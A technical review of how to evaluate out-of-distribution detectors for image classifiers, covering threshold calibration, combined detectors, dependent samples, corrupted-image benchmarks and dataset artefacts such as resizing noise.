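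*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) applied fixed thresholds to three collections of scans from healthy people, recorded with different protocols. The false-positive rates differed widely between the collections, even though the thresholds were set on diverse validation data. The paper suggests that lower image quality and unfamiliar scanners were among the reasons. It chose the thresholds to give the best lesion segmentation rather than to meet a nominal false-positive rate, so only the differences between collections count as evidence here.

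A gap between the calibration and test sets is sometimes unavoidable. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) uses short stretches of recording from a particle-physics experiment, with the calibration and test data taken weeks apart. It tests the assumption that the two sets are exchangeable by measuring the clean rejection rate at a nominal 1%. Detectors that miss this target by different amounts can't be ranked by their detection rates, so the paper also reports detection rates with each threshold adjusted to reject exactly 1% of the clean test data.

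A high rejection rate on new data doesn't mean the classifier has become less accurate. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that judge batches of 128 inputs from a changed source. On one census dataset, the classifier was 9.4 percentage points more accurate after the change, yet 12 of the 15 baseline monitors raised an alarm on practically every batch. The monitors had detected a real difference in the data. Whether these alarms count as false depends on what the evaluator has declared OOD.

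The scoring rule must also stay the same between calibration and testing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover their main results, because they used known OOD data to choose a learning rate. Detectors that update themselves in use are a harder case. Some add the inputs they judge to be OOD to a reference collection and score later inputs against it. Balachandran found that when OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, over 90% of such a collection could be ID inputs. The clean rejection rate then had no fixed relation to the nominal rate.

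The straightforward repair is to recalibrate on fresh inputs from the new source, but someone has to confirm that these are ID. Balachandran proves that unlabelled data can't settle the matter. Suppose a detector set at 10% starts to reject 14.5% of a stream. Two explanations fit equally well:

- The ID inputs have changed, and 14.5% of them now score above the threshold.
- The ID inputs are as before, and 5% of the stream consists of OOD inputs that all score above the threshold. The detector rejects these and 10% of the other 95%, which makes 5% + 9.5%.

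If the OOD scores are distributed exactly like the upper tail of the old ID scores, the two streams are identical. A method without labels must then choose the same threshold for both. To bring the clean rate in the first case back to 10%, it has to raise the threshold until it rejects 10/14.5 of what it rejected before. In the second case it would therefore catch only 69% of the OOD inputs. With π for the share of OOD inputs, the general ceiling on detection is

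> α / (π + α(1 − π))

Balachandran's own method for recalibrating without labels has a similar drawback. At a nominal rejection rate of 10%, it lowered the average clean rejection rate from 19.4% to 4.2% where the data had drifted, but it kept a median of only 67% of the detection rate available with labels. Evaluators normally know which test inputs are clean, so labelled recalibration is the better choice for them.

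### Several detectors joined into one

Different scores catch different foreign inputs, so a system may run several detectors and reject an input if any of them does. Three detectors set at 5% each will then reject 15% of clean inputs if they never reject the same one, 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) if they are independent, and 5% if they always agree. The sign of this fault is that each detector has the right clean rejection rate by itself but the combination does not.

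The simplest repair is to divide α by the number of detectors. Three detectors at 1.67% each can't exceed 5% on average, however they are related. Magesh and colleagues use a rule that also takes account of agreement between scores. With K scores, it sorts the conformal p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

> α · i / (K · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

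For three scores and α = 5%, the rule rejects if the smallest p-value is at most 0.9%, the two smallest are both at most 1.8%, or all three are at most 2.7%. (The full version lowers these limits a little more to allow for an unlucky calibration set.) A single low p-value has to be lower than under plain division, but several moderately low ones can be enough.

Combining scores improved detection in their experiments. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, a ResNet34 and a clean rejection rate of 10%, a single score based on distances in the network's last hidden layer detected between 83% and 91% of the inputs from each of four other datasets. A combination of eleven scores detected between 97% and 98%.

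Both corrections are designed for the worst possible relation between the scores, so the actual clean rate may be well below α. An evaluator with enough data can avoid this by using the smallest p-value as a new score and setting one threshold for it on a separate held-out set. The ordinary guarantee then applies because there is only one detector. Bomatter and colleagues did essentially this with their two statistics.

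### Inputs that depend on each other

Ten thousand video frames are not ten thousand independent inputs. If they come from 100 clips of 100 frames, and the frames of a clip tend to be accepted or rejected together, the clean rate varies almost as much as if there were 100 inputs. Balachandran gives a formula for the effective number when n inputs arrive in independent blocks of lengths l₁, l₂ and so on:

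> effective number = n² / (l₁² + l₂² + …)

For the clips, this gives an effective sample size of 10,000² / (100 × 100²) = 100. The test set's contribution to the standard deviation at α = 5% grows from 0.22 to 2.2 percentage points, so a clean rate of 8% is no longer surprising. The calibration set has the same problem, since a thousand frames from ten such clips count as about ten independent inputs, fewer than the 19 that a 5% test needs.

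The formula gives a worst case, since frames within a clip are rarely all alike. Resampling gives a more realistic range. The ATLAS paper draws whole recording runs with replacement 1,000 times and recomputes its rates each time. The same can be done with clips, patients or production batches.

Splitting the data frame by frame hides the problem, because neighbouring frames end up in both the calibration set and the test set. The clean rejection rate then comes out close to α even if it would be far from α on a new clip. Each clip should go entirely into one set or the other.

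*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) likewise recommends calibrating on independent units, such as specimens, when images of the same item resemble each other. It adds that 150 normal images can't guarantee a clean rejection rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Even with the threshold at the highest of 150 independent scores, the chance of a realised rate above 1% is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 independent scores. If the 150 images show only 30 specimens, they provide far fewer than 150 independent scores, so the shortfall is much larger.

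### Groups with unequal rates

A detector can have a serious fault even if its clean rejection rate is exactly 5%. If it rejects 2% of the inputs in a group that makes up 90% of the data, and 32% of the rest, the average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so none of the checks above would reveal the problem.

*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a monitor for a space launcher, tested on simulated data. The monitor scores overlapping windows of sensor readings with a threshold at 1%, but the paper acknowledges that the threshold's guarantee fails because the windows are dependent. When a single rejected window was enough to flag a whole flight trajectory, the monitor flagged 9 of 60 trajectories in one known class and none in the three others. The paper settled on a limit of 100 rejected windows, although clearing all nine trajectories would have required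 a limit of at least 2,107.

How common a class is in the training data can also matter. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) found that it affected which classes the wrongly rejected ID images came from.

In some cases no choice of threshold helps. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) examines software for recognising machine-written essays. Suppose 10% of students write so much like a machine that the probability of any verdict on their work is within 5 percentage points of its probability on machine text. A detector that catches 80% of machine text must then flag at least 75% of these students' own essays, which alone adds at least 7.5 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. Flagging fewer of these essays requires catching less machine text or finding a better score.

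Where the score does separate the groups from OOD inputs, each group can have its own threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a numerical example with an ordinary classifier. At a common threshold, the false-positive rates were 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other. Moving the second group's threshold made the rates nearly equal, but it did so by raising that group's rate to about 27%. Calibrating each group at the same α avoids this because it sets the level of the rates as well as making them equal.

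Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more data, because each threshold is calibrated only on that group's inputs. At α = 5%, dividing 1,000 calibration inputs among ten equal groups raises the standard deviation of each group's clean rejection rate from 0.69 to 2.1 percentage points, and restoring the original precision takes 10,000 inputs in total. ImageNet-1K's validation set has 50 images per class, too few to set a 1% threshold for any single class. Merging classes with similar scores gives each threshold more data but weakens the guarantee for each class.

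SDIM-logit already has a threshold for each class, so it needs only better data to set them. Using 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images would give about 500 per predicted class. If each threshold were set to reject 1% of its class's images, the rejection rate for each class would have a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points. The images used for each class should include those that the model wrongly assigned to it.

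An evaluator who checks 20 groups will find, on average, one whose rejection rate falls outside its 95% range by chance alone. The evaluator should therefore recheck any group with a surprising rate on fresh data before changing a threshold for it.

### What a correct clean rate leaves open

A detector that ignores its input can pass every check so far. If it gives each input a random score and its threshold rejects 5% of a calibration set, its clean rejection rate will be about the intended 5% in every group and at every site. Its detection rate will also be about 5% on any OOD dataset.

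Magesh and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a detector adds two scores that are independent and normally distributed on ID inputs. On some OOD inputs, the first score is higher by 1 and the second is lower by 1, so the sum has the same distribution as on ID inputs. The detector then does no better than random rejection on these OOD inputs, even though each score alone would help distinguish them. The clean rejection rate can also fail to reflect training quality. Bomatter and colleagues note that a poorer generative model should miss more OOD inputs but leave their detector's false-positive rate unchanged.

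A detection rate should therefore be compared with the measured clean rejection rate, not with zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on pairs of images rejected 0% of both clean and out-of-distribution data, so it did no better than rejecting at random. At M = 10, the PixelCNN typicality test did worse than random on NotMNIST, rejecting 1% of its batches and 4% of the clean ones.

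## Reading the rejection rate on corrupted inputs

Clean inputs have a target rejection rate, α, but there is no agreed target for corrupted inputs. Whether SDIM-logit's rejection rates of 29.87% to 67.56% on CIFAR-10-C are good or bad depends on what the detector is for.

### What the corruption sets contain

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by running 15 image-damaging algorithms over ImageNet's validation pictures. They made CIFAR-10-C from CIFAR-10 in the same way. The algorithms fall into four groups:

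- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, as from low light or bit errors
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm has five severity levels, which gives 75 damaged versions of every picture. The correct label never changes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built these sets to test classifiers, which should still recognise a dog through some fog. They measured classification errors rather than rejections, so their benchmark doesn't define what a detector should do with these images.

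Severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions, since fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. A single rate for "severity 3" therefore averages over mild and destructive damage, and a breakdown by corruption type is more informative. Each severity level of CIFAR-10-C holds 150,000 images, but these are corrupted versions of only 10,000 pictures, so the sampling error is larger than it would be for 150,000 different pictures. ImageNet-C also stores every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so a detector that reacts to compression could reject some images of all 15 corruption types for that reason alone. Saving the clean images the same way and measuring their rejection rate again would show whether this happens.

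### Three purposes and a blurred dog

A classifier may still label a blurred photograph of a dog "dog". Whether the detector should then reject the photograph depends on which of three purposes the detector serves.

A detector meant to find new classes should ideally reject corrupted images at the same rate as clean ones. This fits the field's usual convention that only semantic shift counts as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector built from several classifiers, supports the convention by arguing that the classifier should be able to handle covariate-shifted inputs. The detector should therefore accept a blurred image of a dog even if the classifier answers "cat", since dogs are a known class and the mistake is the classifier's.

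**Finding wrong answers.** Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards incorrect predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and notes that it avoids having to define OOD. The detector should accept a blurred image of a dog if the classifier answers "dog" and reject it if the classifier answers "cat". The ideal rejection rate therefore equals the classifier's error rate and changes when the classifier improves. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the main reason for using this standard, which is that in most applications it is unrealistic to assume that only changes of class make a classifier fail.

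**Finding any departure from the training data.** *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network's output unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of safety engineering, likewise describes detectors that check whether incoming data stay similar enough to the training data. Such a detector should reject the blurred dog even though the classifier's answer is right, if no training picture was comparably blurred. The argument is that the user cannot know the answer is right, because the classifier's accuracy was measured on sharp pictures and is no evidence about blurred ones.

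For the SDIM-logit detector with the ResNeXt classifier, the purposes imply these targets:

| Purpose | Blurred dog, answer "dog" | Blurred dog, answer "cat" | Ideal rejection rate, severity 1 | Ideal rejection rate, severity 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find new classes | accept | accept | about 1% | about 1% |
| Find wrong answers | accept | reject | 12.4% | 45.9% |
| Find any departure | reject | reject | 100% | 100% |

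The measured rates, 29.87% and 67.56%, are too high for the first two purposes and too low for the third. Someone who treats the rise as a success is assuming the third purpose, perhaps without noticing.

Safety engineers define "OOD" a little differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection in images taken during landing, separates breaches of the specified operating conditions from departures from the training data. It reserves "OOD" for images that meet the specification but still differ from what the model learned. If the specification rules out fog, a foggy runway breaches it, and the system can detect this from weather data or the image's brightness and contrast. A designer who wants blurred dogs refused could similarly specify a minimum sharpness. Sharpness is easier to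 test than similarity to the training data, and checking it leaves less for the OOD detector to do.

The score has to suit the purpose as well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that uncertainty-based scores measure a classifier's doubt about which known label applies, not whether the input comes from another distribution. If the classifier labels a blurred dog with high confidence, the largest-probability method gives the image a low uncertainty score, however strong the blur. That is the desired behaviour for catching wrong answers, but it makes the method poor at detecting blur.

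### Splitting the rejections

The raw rejection rate adds together right answers that the detector threw away and wrong answers that it stopped. Three published numbers are enough to separate them: the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set (a), the rejection rate (r) and the accuracy on accepted images (b). The detector accepts a share 1 − r of the images, and the classifier is right on a share b of those. The classifier was right on a share a of all images, so the difference is what the detector discarded:

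> correct answers lost = a − (1 − r) × b
>
> errors caught = r − correct answers lost

The rejected inputs that were classified correctly and those that were misclassified are both given as shares of the whole test set. Dividing the first share by the accuracy a gives the fraction of correct answers lost, and dividing the second by 1 − a gives the fraction of errors caught.

At severity 1, Wang reports an accuracy of 87.60%, a rejection rate of 29.87% and an accuracy of 97.85% on accepted images. Accepted and correct images make up 70.13% × 97.85% = 68.62% of the set. The detector therefore lost 87.60 − 68.62 = 18.98 points of correct answers, and the other 10.89 points of rejections were errors. The classifier made 12.40 points of errors in total, so the detector caught 88% of them. The same calculation for every level gives:

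| Test set | Rejected | Correct answers lost (points) | Errors caught (points) | Share of correct answers lost | Share of errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 4.19% | 1.58 | 2.61 | 2% | 55% |
| Severity 1 | 29.87% | 18.98 | 10.89 | 22% | 88% |
| Severity 2 | 40.32% | 23.15 | 17.17 | 29% | 89% |
| Severity 3 | 48.80% | 25.10 | 23.70 | 34% | 91% |
| Severity 4 | 57.05% | 26.16 | 30.89 | 40% | 91% |
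| Severity 5 | 67.56% | 26.63 | 40.93 | 49% | 89% |

The rejection rate rises by 37.7 points from severity 1 to severity 5, and 30.0 of those points are additional errors that the detector catches. The detector catches about nine errors in ten at every level, so most of the rise comes from the classifier making more mistakes. But the detector gets worse at keeping correct answers, discarding 22% of them at severity 1 and 49% at severity 5.

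The share of rejections that were mistaken moves in the opposite direction. At severity 1, 64% of the rejected images had been classified correctly, but at severity 5 only 39% had. The share falls because fewer correct answers are left to reject, not because the detector improves, so it is a poor figure to compare across severities.

Rejecting 67.56% of the severity-5 images at random would remove 67.56% of the errors and the same share of the correct answers. SDIM-logit does clearly better, removing 89% of the errors and 49% of the correct answers. A fairer comparison would be with the classifier's largest probability, thresholded to reject the same number of images, but Wang doesn't report this comparison.

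The split also helps distinguish a bad score from a bad threshold. When the rejection rate exceeds the classifier's error rate, even a perfect score leads to the rejection of some correct answers, and the minimum loss is the difference between the two rates. At severity 1 that minimum is 29.87 − 12.40 = 17.47 points, and SDIM-logit lost 18.98. Its score separated errors from correct answers well, and nearly all the loss came from rejecting too many images. At severity 5 the minimum is 21.66 points and the actual loss is 26.63, so the score does somewhat worse there. The minimum can be calculated from the accuracy and the rejection rate alone, so it is useful for tables that omit the accuracy on accepted images.

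Lowering the threshold further would have done more harm than good at severity 1. Wang's alternative setting, the 2nd percentile, rejects another 2.57 percentage points of the images, and 2.34 of those points are correctly classified images.

The detector rejects fewer corrupted images at every severity with the smaller ResNet-18 than with ResNeXt. This lower rate alone doesn't show which version is better, because there is a trade-off between catching errors and keeping correct answers. At severity 1, the ResNet-18 version rejects 79% of errors and 16% of correct answers, compared with 88% and 22% for the ResNeXt version.

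An evaluator should therefore report the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers lost in place of the raw rate, together with the classifier's accuracy. Nobody loses information by this, because the raw rate can be recovered:

> r = a × (share of correct answers lost) + (1 − a) × (share of errors caught)

The loss is best calculated for each corruption and severity before averaging. Putting the row of means from Wang's table into the formula gives a loss of 24.5 points, while the true average over the five severities is 24.0. The discrepancy is small here but would grow if the levels differed more.

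### Detectors ranked by the answers they stop

Even on clean images, the ranking of two detectors can reverse depending on whether the goal is to find new classes or wrong answers. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the largest-probability score with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged FPR95 over four foreign datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The largest-probability score was 27.54 points worse than GradNorm when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.55 points better when only the correctly classified ones did.

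The cause is the high threshold needed to accept 95% of validation images. A ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's validation images, and the largest-probability score tends to rate these as foreign because the classifier's confidence in them is low. The detector must still accept at least 19 of those 24 percentage points, which requires a threshold that also lets many OOD images through. Removing the misclassified images from the ID set removes the problem. The conventional test therefore penalises a detector for rejecting images that the classifier gets wrong, which is reasonable if the detector is meant to find new classes but perverse if it is meant to find errors.

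Zhu and colleagues call their alternative human-centric because it depends on whether the model's answer matches the label a person gave. They measure the detection error rate, which is the share of all test images on which the detector rejected a correct answer or accepted an incorrect one. They applied it to nine detectors, 45 classifiers and eight test sets, including ImageNet-C. On the ResNet-50 with thresholds at a nominal 1%, the error rate on ImageNet-C was 25.3% for the largest-probability score and 48.8% for GradNorm. No detector consistently did much better than the largest-probability score, the oldest and simplest of the nine.

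That result supports the warning from Guérin and colleagues that rankings from OOD tests don't identify the best monitor for catching errors. It is weaker evidence about the newer detectors' ability to find new classes, which was the goal of most of their designers. The thresholds are also a weakness because Zhu and colleagues set them on correctly classified training images, as Wang did, so the true rejection rates on clean images may be well above the nominal ones.

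Measured by detection error rate, SDIM-logit is worse than having no detector at severities 1 to 3. At severity 1, it rejects correct answers on 18.98% of images and accepts errors on 1.51%, for a total of 20.5%, whereas accepting every image would give 12.4%. SDIM-logit does better only at the two highest severities, with 29.3% against 34.0% at severity 4 and 31.6% against 45.9% at severity 5.

This verdict depends on the measure's assumption that rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one. At severity 1 the detector loses 18.98 / 10.89, or 1.7, correct answers for each error it catches, so it is worth using if an accepted error does more than 1.7 times the harm of a needless rejection. At severity 5 this threshold falls to 0.65. Where a wrong answer could injure someone and a rejection takes a minute of a technician's time, SDIM-logit is worth using at every severity,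 and a low detection error rate is the wrong goal.

### Full-spectrum evaluation

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced a test for detectors meant to find new classes. A full-spectrum evaluation adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID test set and leaves the OOD sets unchanged. A detector does badly if it rates a corrupted image of a known class, such as a dog, as more out-of-distribution than a clean image of a class the classifier wasn't trained on.

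Detectors that had looked nearly perfect failed this test. In one experiment, the network was trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the OOD images were letters from NotMNIST. The energy score, which combines a network's logits into one number, had an AUROC of 0.997 with clean digits as the ID set. Yang and colleagues then added digits from two other sources to the ID set. One source was SVHN, whose house numbers are OOD for Wang's CIFAR-10 classifier but belong to the known classes of a digit classifier. The AUROC fell to 0.255, far below chance. The added digits outnumber the clean ones by about 3.5 to 1, so if the same network produced both figures, the energy score ranked an added digit as more OOD than a letter about 95% of the time.

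A medical experiment had a similar result. The network had learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source, and the ID test set also included X-rays from two other sources. The OOD images were CT scans. The largest-probability score had an AUROC of 0.113, which means it usually rated a CT scan as less out-of-distribution than an X-ray.

Yang and colleagues blame the detectors' reliance on appearance. They built a score from the means and standard deviations in the network's first layer, which capture an image's style and very little of its content. On the original digit benchmark, which has no shifted ID images, this score reached an AUROC above 0.997 on every OOD dataset. They then subtracted the style score from a score based on the network's later features, which raised the AUROC on the letters to 0.967 in the full-spectrum test. But appearance is also a useful cue.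 On the original benchmark, the corrected score's FPR95 for photographs of textures was 90.7%, compared with 0.2% for the energy score.

Zhang and colleagues ran the larger version in *OpenOOD v1.5*. For ImageNet-1K, they added a random sample of 10,000 ImageNet-C images, ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the classes) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs of the original classes). Most detectors' AUROC on the near-OOD datasets fell by more than 0.10. The figures below are for a ResNet-50. The detector SHE compares an image's internal representation with stored representations of training images.

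| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest probability | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |

The smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662, belonged to MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and uses both levels to classify and detect.

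These averages understate the effect, because clean images make up 45,000 of the roughly 95,000 images counted as ID. For the largest-probability score, the fall from 0.760 to 0.608 implies an AUROC of about 0.47 on the shifted images alone, so the detector is slightly worse than guessing at telling shifted images of known classes from near-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for wanting detectors to accept such images. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call an altered picture of a dog unknown, and a detector that rejects the picture wastes the classifier's ability to handle the change. The second reason applies only when the classifier can handle the change. Its accuracy falls from 76.18% on the clean images to 54.35% on the widened set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images alone. A detector with a perfect score on this test would accept all the shifted images,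 including the roughly two-thirds that the classifier gets wrong. Full-spectrum evaluation is a sound test of whether a detector mistakes a change in appearance for a new class, but it doesn't show that the accepted answers are safe to use.

Better classifiers would narrow this conflict, and some evidence suggests that training can improve both accuracy and detection. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered images, raised accuracy on the widened set from 54.35% to 57.46%. It also raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result Zhang and colleagues obtained in this setting.

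The approach remains in use. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports both ordinary and full-spectrum results on ImageNet. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a harder variant in which every ID image is covariate-shifted and the OOD images differ only in class. On this variant, established detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69. The paper's method reached 0.80 but still accepted 56% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

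### Rejecting degraded images on purpose

Some systems should refuse blurred images, so for them a high rejection rate on corrupted inputs is a good result. The case for refusing is strongest when a failure can't be detected from the output. For example, an object detector may find no pedestrians because the lens is covered in frost. Its output is then the same as for an empty road, with no individual prediction that could look doubtful.

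Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built a monitor for corrupted images. They attach a small network to an object detector's internal features and train it on artificially damaged pictures. The network is trained to give similar outputs for different pictures with the same damage and dissimilar outputs for pictures with different damage, so it learns to represent the damage and ignore the scene. A picture's score is the distance between its output and the average output for clean training images. They set a threshold on clean validation images for a chosen false-positive rate and then keep it fixed, although a change of camera may require recalibration.

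On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the monitor separated clean from corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.886 at severity 1 and 0.971 at severity 5. The test corruptions were not identical to those used in training. The best general-purpose OOD scores computed from the same object detector's features reached only about 0.66 at severity 1 and 0.86 at severity 5. So an ordinary OOD detector may be a weak tool even for someone who wants to reject degraded images, particularly when the damage is mild.

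Real weather was harder to detect than artificial corruptions. Across three driving datasets, the AUROC for telling heavy snow, rain or dense fog from normal conditions ranged from 0.64 to 0.91. After Becker and colleagues added synthetic weather to the training, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. Good results on artificial corruptions are therefore only partial evidence that a detector will work on camera images from a real snowstorm.

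Becker and colleagues state that their score doesn't predict failure on an individual image, because objects can remain easy to detect in a degraded image and a detector can fail on a clean one. Their monitor warns when conditions have left the normal range, and the system can then take another picture, clean up the image or switch to a different model.

None of those responses would help with an animal the classifier has no label for, which has to be sent to a person. A system that needs both kinds of warning works better with two detectors, with separate thresholds and separately reported rates, than with one that rejects both blurred dogs and unknown animals. The combined false rejection rate still has to be controlled, but the evaluator can then judge each detector on corrupted images by its purpose, since the degradation monitor should reject them and the new-class detector should accept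 them.

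## What rejecting an obviously foreign dataset shows

The most impressive figure in Table A is the last one, SDIM-logit's 98.54% rejection rate on SVHN's house numbers. The detector, built on a CIFAR-10 classifier, rejected only 4.19% of clean CIFAR-10 images. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. It shows that the score responds to some difference between the two datasets, and that the threshold lies between most of the CIFAR-10 scores and most of the SVHN scores.

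This result doesn't establish which difference between the datasets the detector responds to. It may be content, since one dataset shows animals and vehicles and the other shows digits, but the pixels also differ in ways unrelated to what the pictures show. Because the score is computed from pixel values, a detector that responded only to one of those unrelated differences could produce the same 98.54%. It would then accept an unknown animal photographed in the style of CIFAR-10.

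### Differences between sources

Apart from content, two image datasets can differ in:

- **resolution and resizing:** larger pictures have to be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels for a CIFAR-10 model, and the shrinking method leaves traces
- **colour and contrast:** SVHN's pixel values vary less than CIFAR-10's
- **smoothness:** neighbouring pixels may be nearly equal in one dataset and very different in another
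- **background:** MNIST's digits stand on a plain background, while most photographs have a busy one
- **collection:** people chose, cropped and filtered the pictures by different rules

Resizing caused trouble in two of the most popular test sets for CIFAR-10 detectors, which are shrunken versions of LSUN (photographs of scenes) and ImageNet. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that a faulty image operation had left artificial noise in both. To find out how much this noise gave away, they built a score that uses no neural network and no class labels:

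> TV(x) = sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels of image x
>
> smoothness score = | TV(x) − average TV of the training images |

They also made new versions of both test sets with a working resize. These are the score's AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

| OOD test set | AUROC of the smoothness score |
| --- | --- |
| LSUN, faulty resize | 0.957 |
| ImageNet, faulty resize | 0.905 |
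| SVHN | 0.859 |
| ImageNet, working resize | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.521 |
| LSUN, working resize | 0.441 |

The new versions contain freshly sampled pictures, so the resize isn't the only thing that changed. Still, the fall from 0.957 to 0.441 leaves little doubt that the noise was the main reason for the original high score. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports an AUROC of 0.949 on resized LSUN for the largest-probability score of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, slightly below the 0.957 from comparing neighbouring pixels.

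SVHN is a milder case, and the table shows that smoothness alone can't explain SDIM-logit's result. If a detector rejects a share d of OOD inputs and a share f of ID inputs, its AUROC is at least d × (1 − f), because every rejected OOD input scores higher than every accepted ID input. With an AUROC of 0.859 and f = 4.19%, the smoothness score could reject at most 0.859 / 0.958, or 90%, of SVHN, and it would probably reject far fewer. SDIM-logit rejected 98.54%, so it must have responded to something else as well, possibly other simple statistics such as contrast.

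The smoothness score takes only a few lines of code, and evaluations should report its result next to the detector's. A detector's 0.95 is unimpressive on a test set where the smoothness score also reaches 0.95.

Detectors trained on examples of OOD images can benefit from shared sources in another way. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on auxiliary images. It scored close to the maximum on the small benchmarks in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* but did poorly on larger ones. The paper attributes most of the success on small benchmarks to overlap between the auxiliary and test images, as measured by distances in the network's feature space. Li and colleagues found a similar dependence, with Outlier Exposure improving detection on most of their new-class test sets but not on MNIST, which looks very different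 from the auxiliary photographs.

### New classes from the same source

Source differences shrink if the foreign classes come from the same collection as the training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built such a test set for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K belong to a much larger collection, ImageNet-21K, whose pictures were gathered by the same procedure. Its categories are arranged in the hierarchy of WordNet, a database of English words. Yang and colleagues started with ImageNet-21K and removed categories in four steps:

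1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, which is a known class.
2. They removed all organisms, because WordNet classifies living things inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for example, but the hierarchy doesn't connect the two.
3. They removed categories that could count as variants of a known class. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect be separating animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably a new sort of animal and not a new class. To avoid this, they widened each known class to the most general category that still kept it apart from the others.
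4. They removed lookalikes by hand. Violas are almost indistinguishable from violins, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, another known class.

The manual selection took 20 hours and left 637 classes. Filtering out mislabelled pictures took another six hours and left 31,807 images. Because the dataset excludes organisms, it can't be used to test whether a detector flags unfamiliar animals or plants.

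Yang and colleagues then compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for four of these scores on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, a hand-selected test set from a different source. Max-Logit uses the largest raw class score instead of the largest probability, ViM combines logits with internal features, and ASH-B removes many of the network's internal activations before scoring.

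| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

On OpenImage-O, the three newer scores beat the oldest one by 3.3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit beat it by 0.7 points and the other two didn't beat it, while the best of all nine scores led by only 0.9 points. Some of the improvement on OpenImage-O therefore probably came from getting better at recognising images from a different source. The two test sets also contain different classes, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

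Max-Logit ranked the new-class images almost exactly as the largest-probability score did. Its small lead came from rating misclassified ImageNet images as more familiar, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the detector to stop wrong answers.

#### Appearance against class at equal distance

Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors respond to changes in appearance only because those changes are larger than changes in class. They matched the two kinds of shift for visual distance, using ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of known classes) for changes in appearance and ImageNet-OOD for changes in class.

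They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image in the feature space of a separate network, trained without labels on a different photo collection. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets of images at similar distances and computed how well a ResNet-50's scores separated each subset from ImageNet-1K. More distant subsets were easier to detect, as expected. But at similar distances, three newer scores (ViM, ReAct and the energy score) detected the renditions of known classes better than the photographs of new classes.

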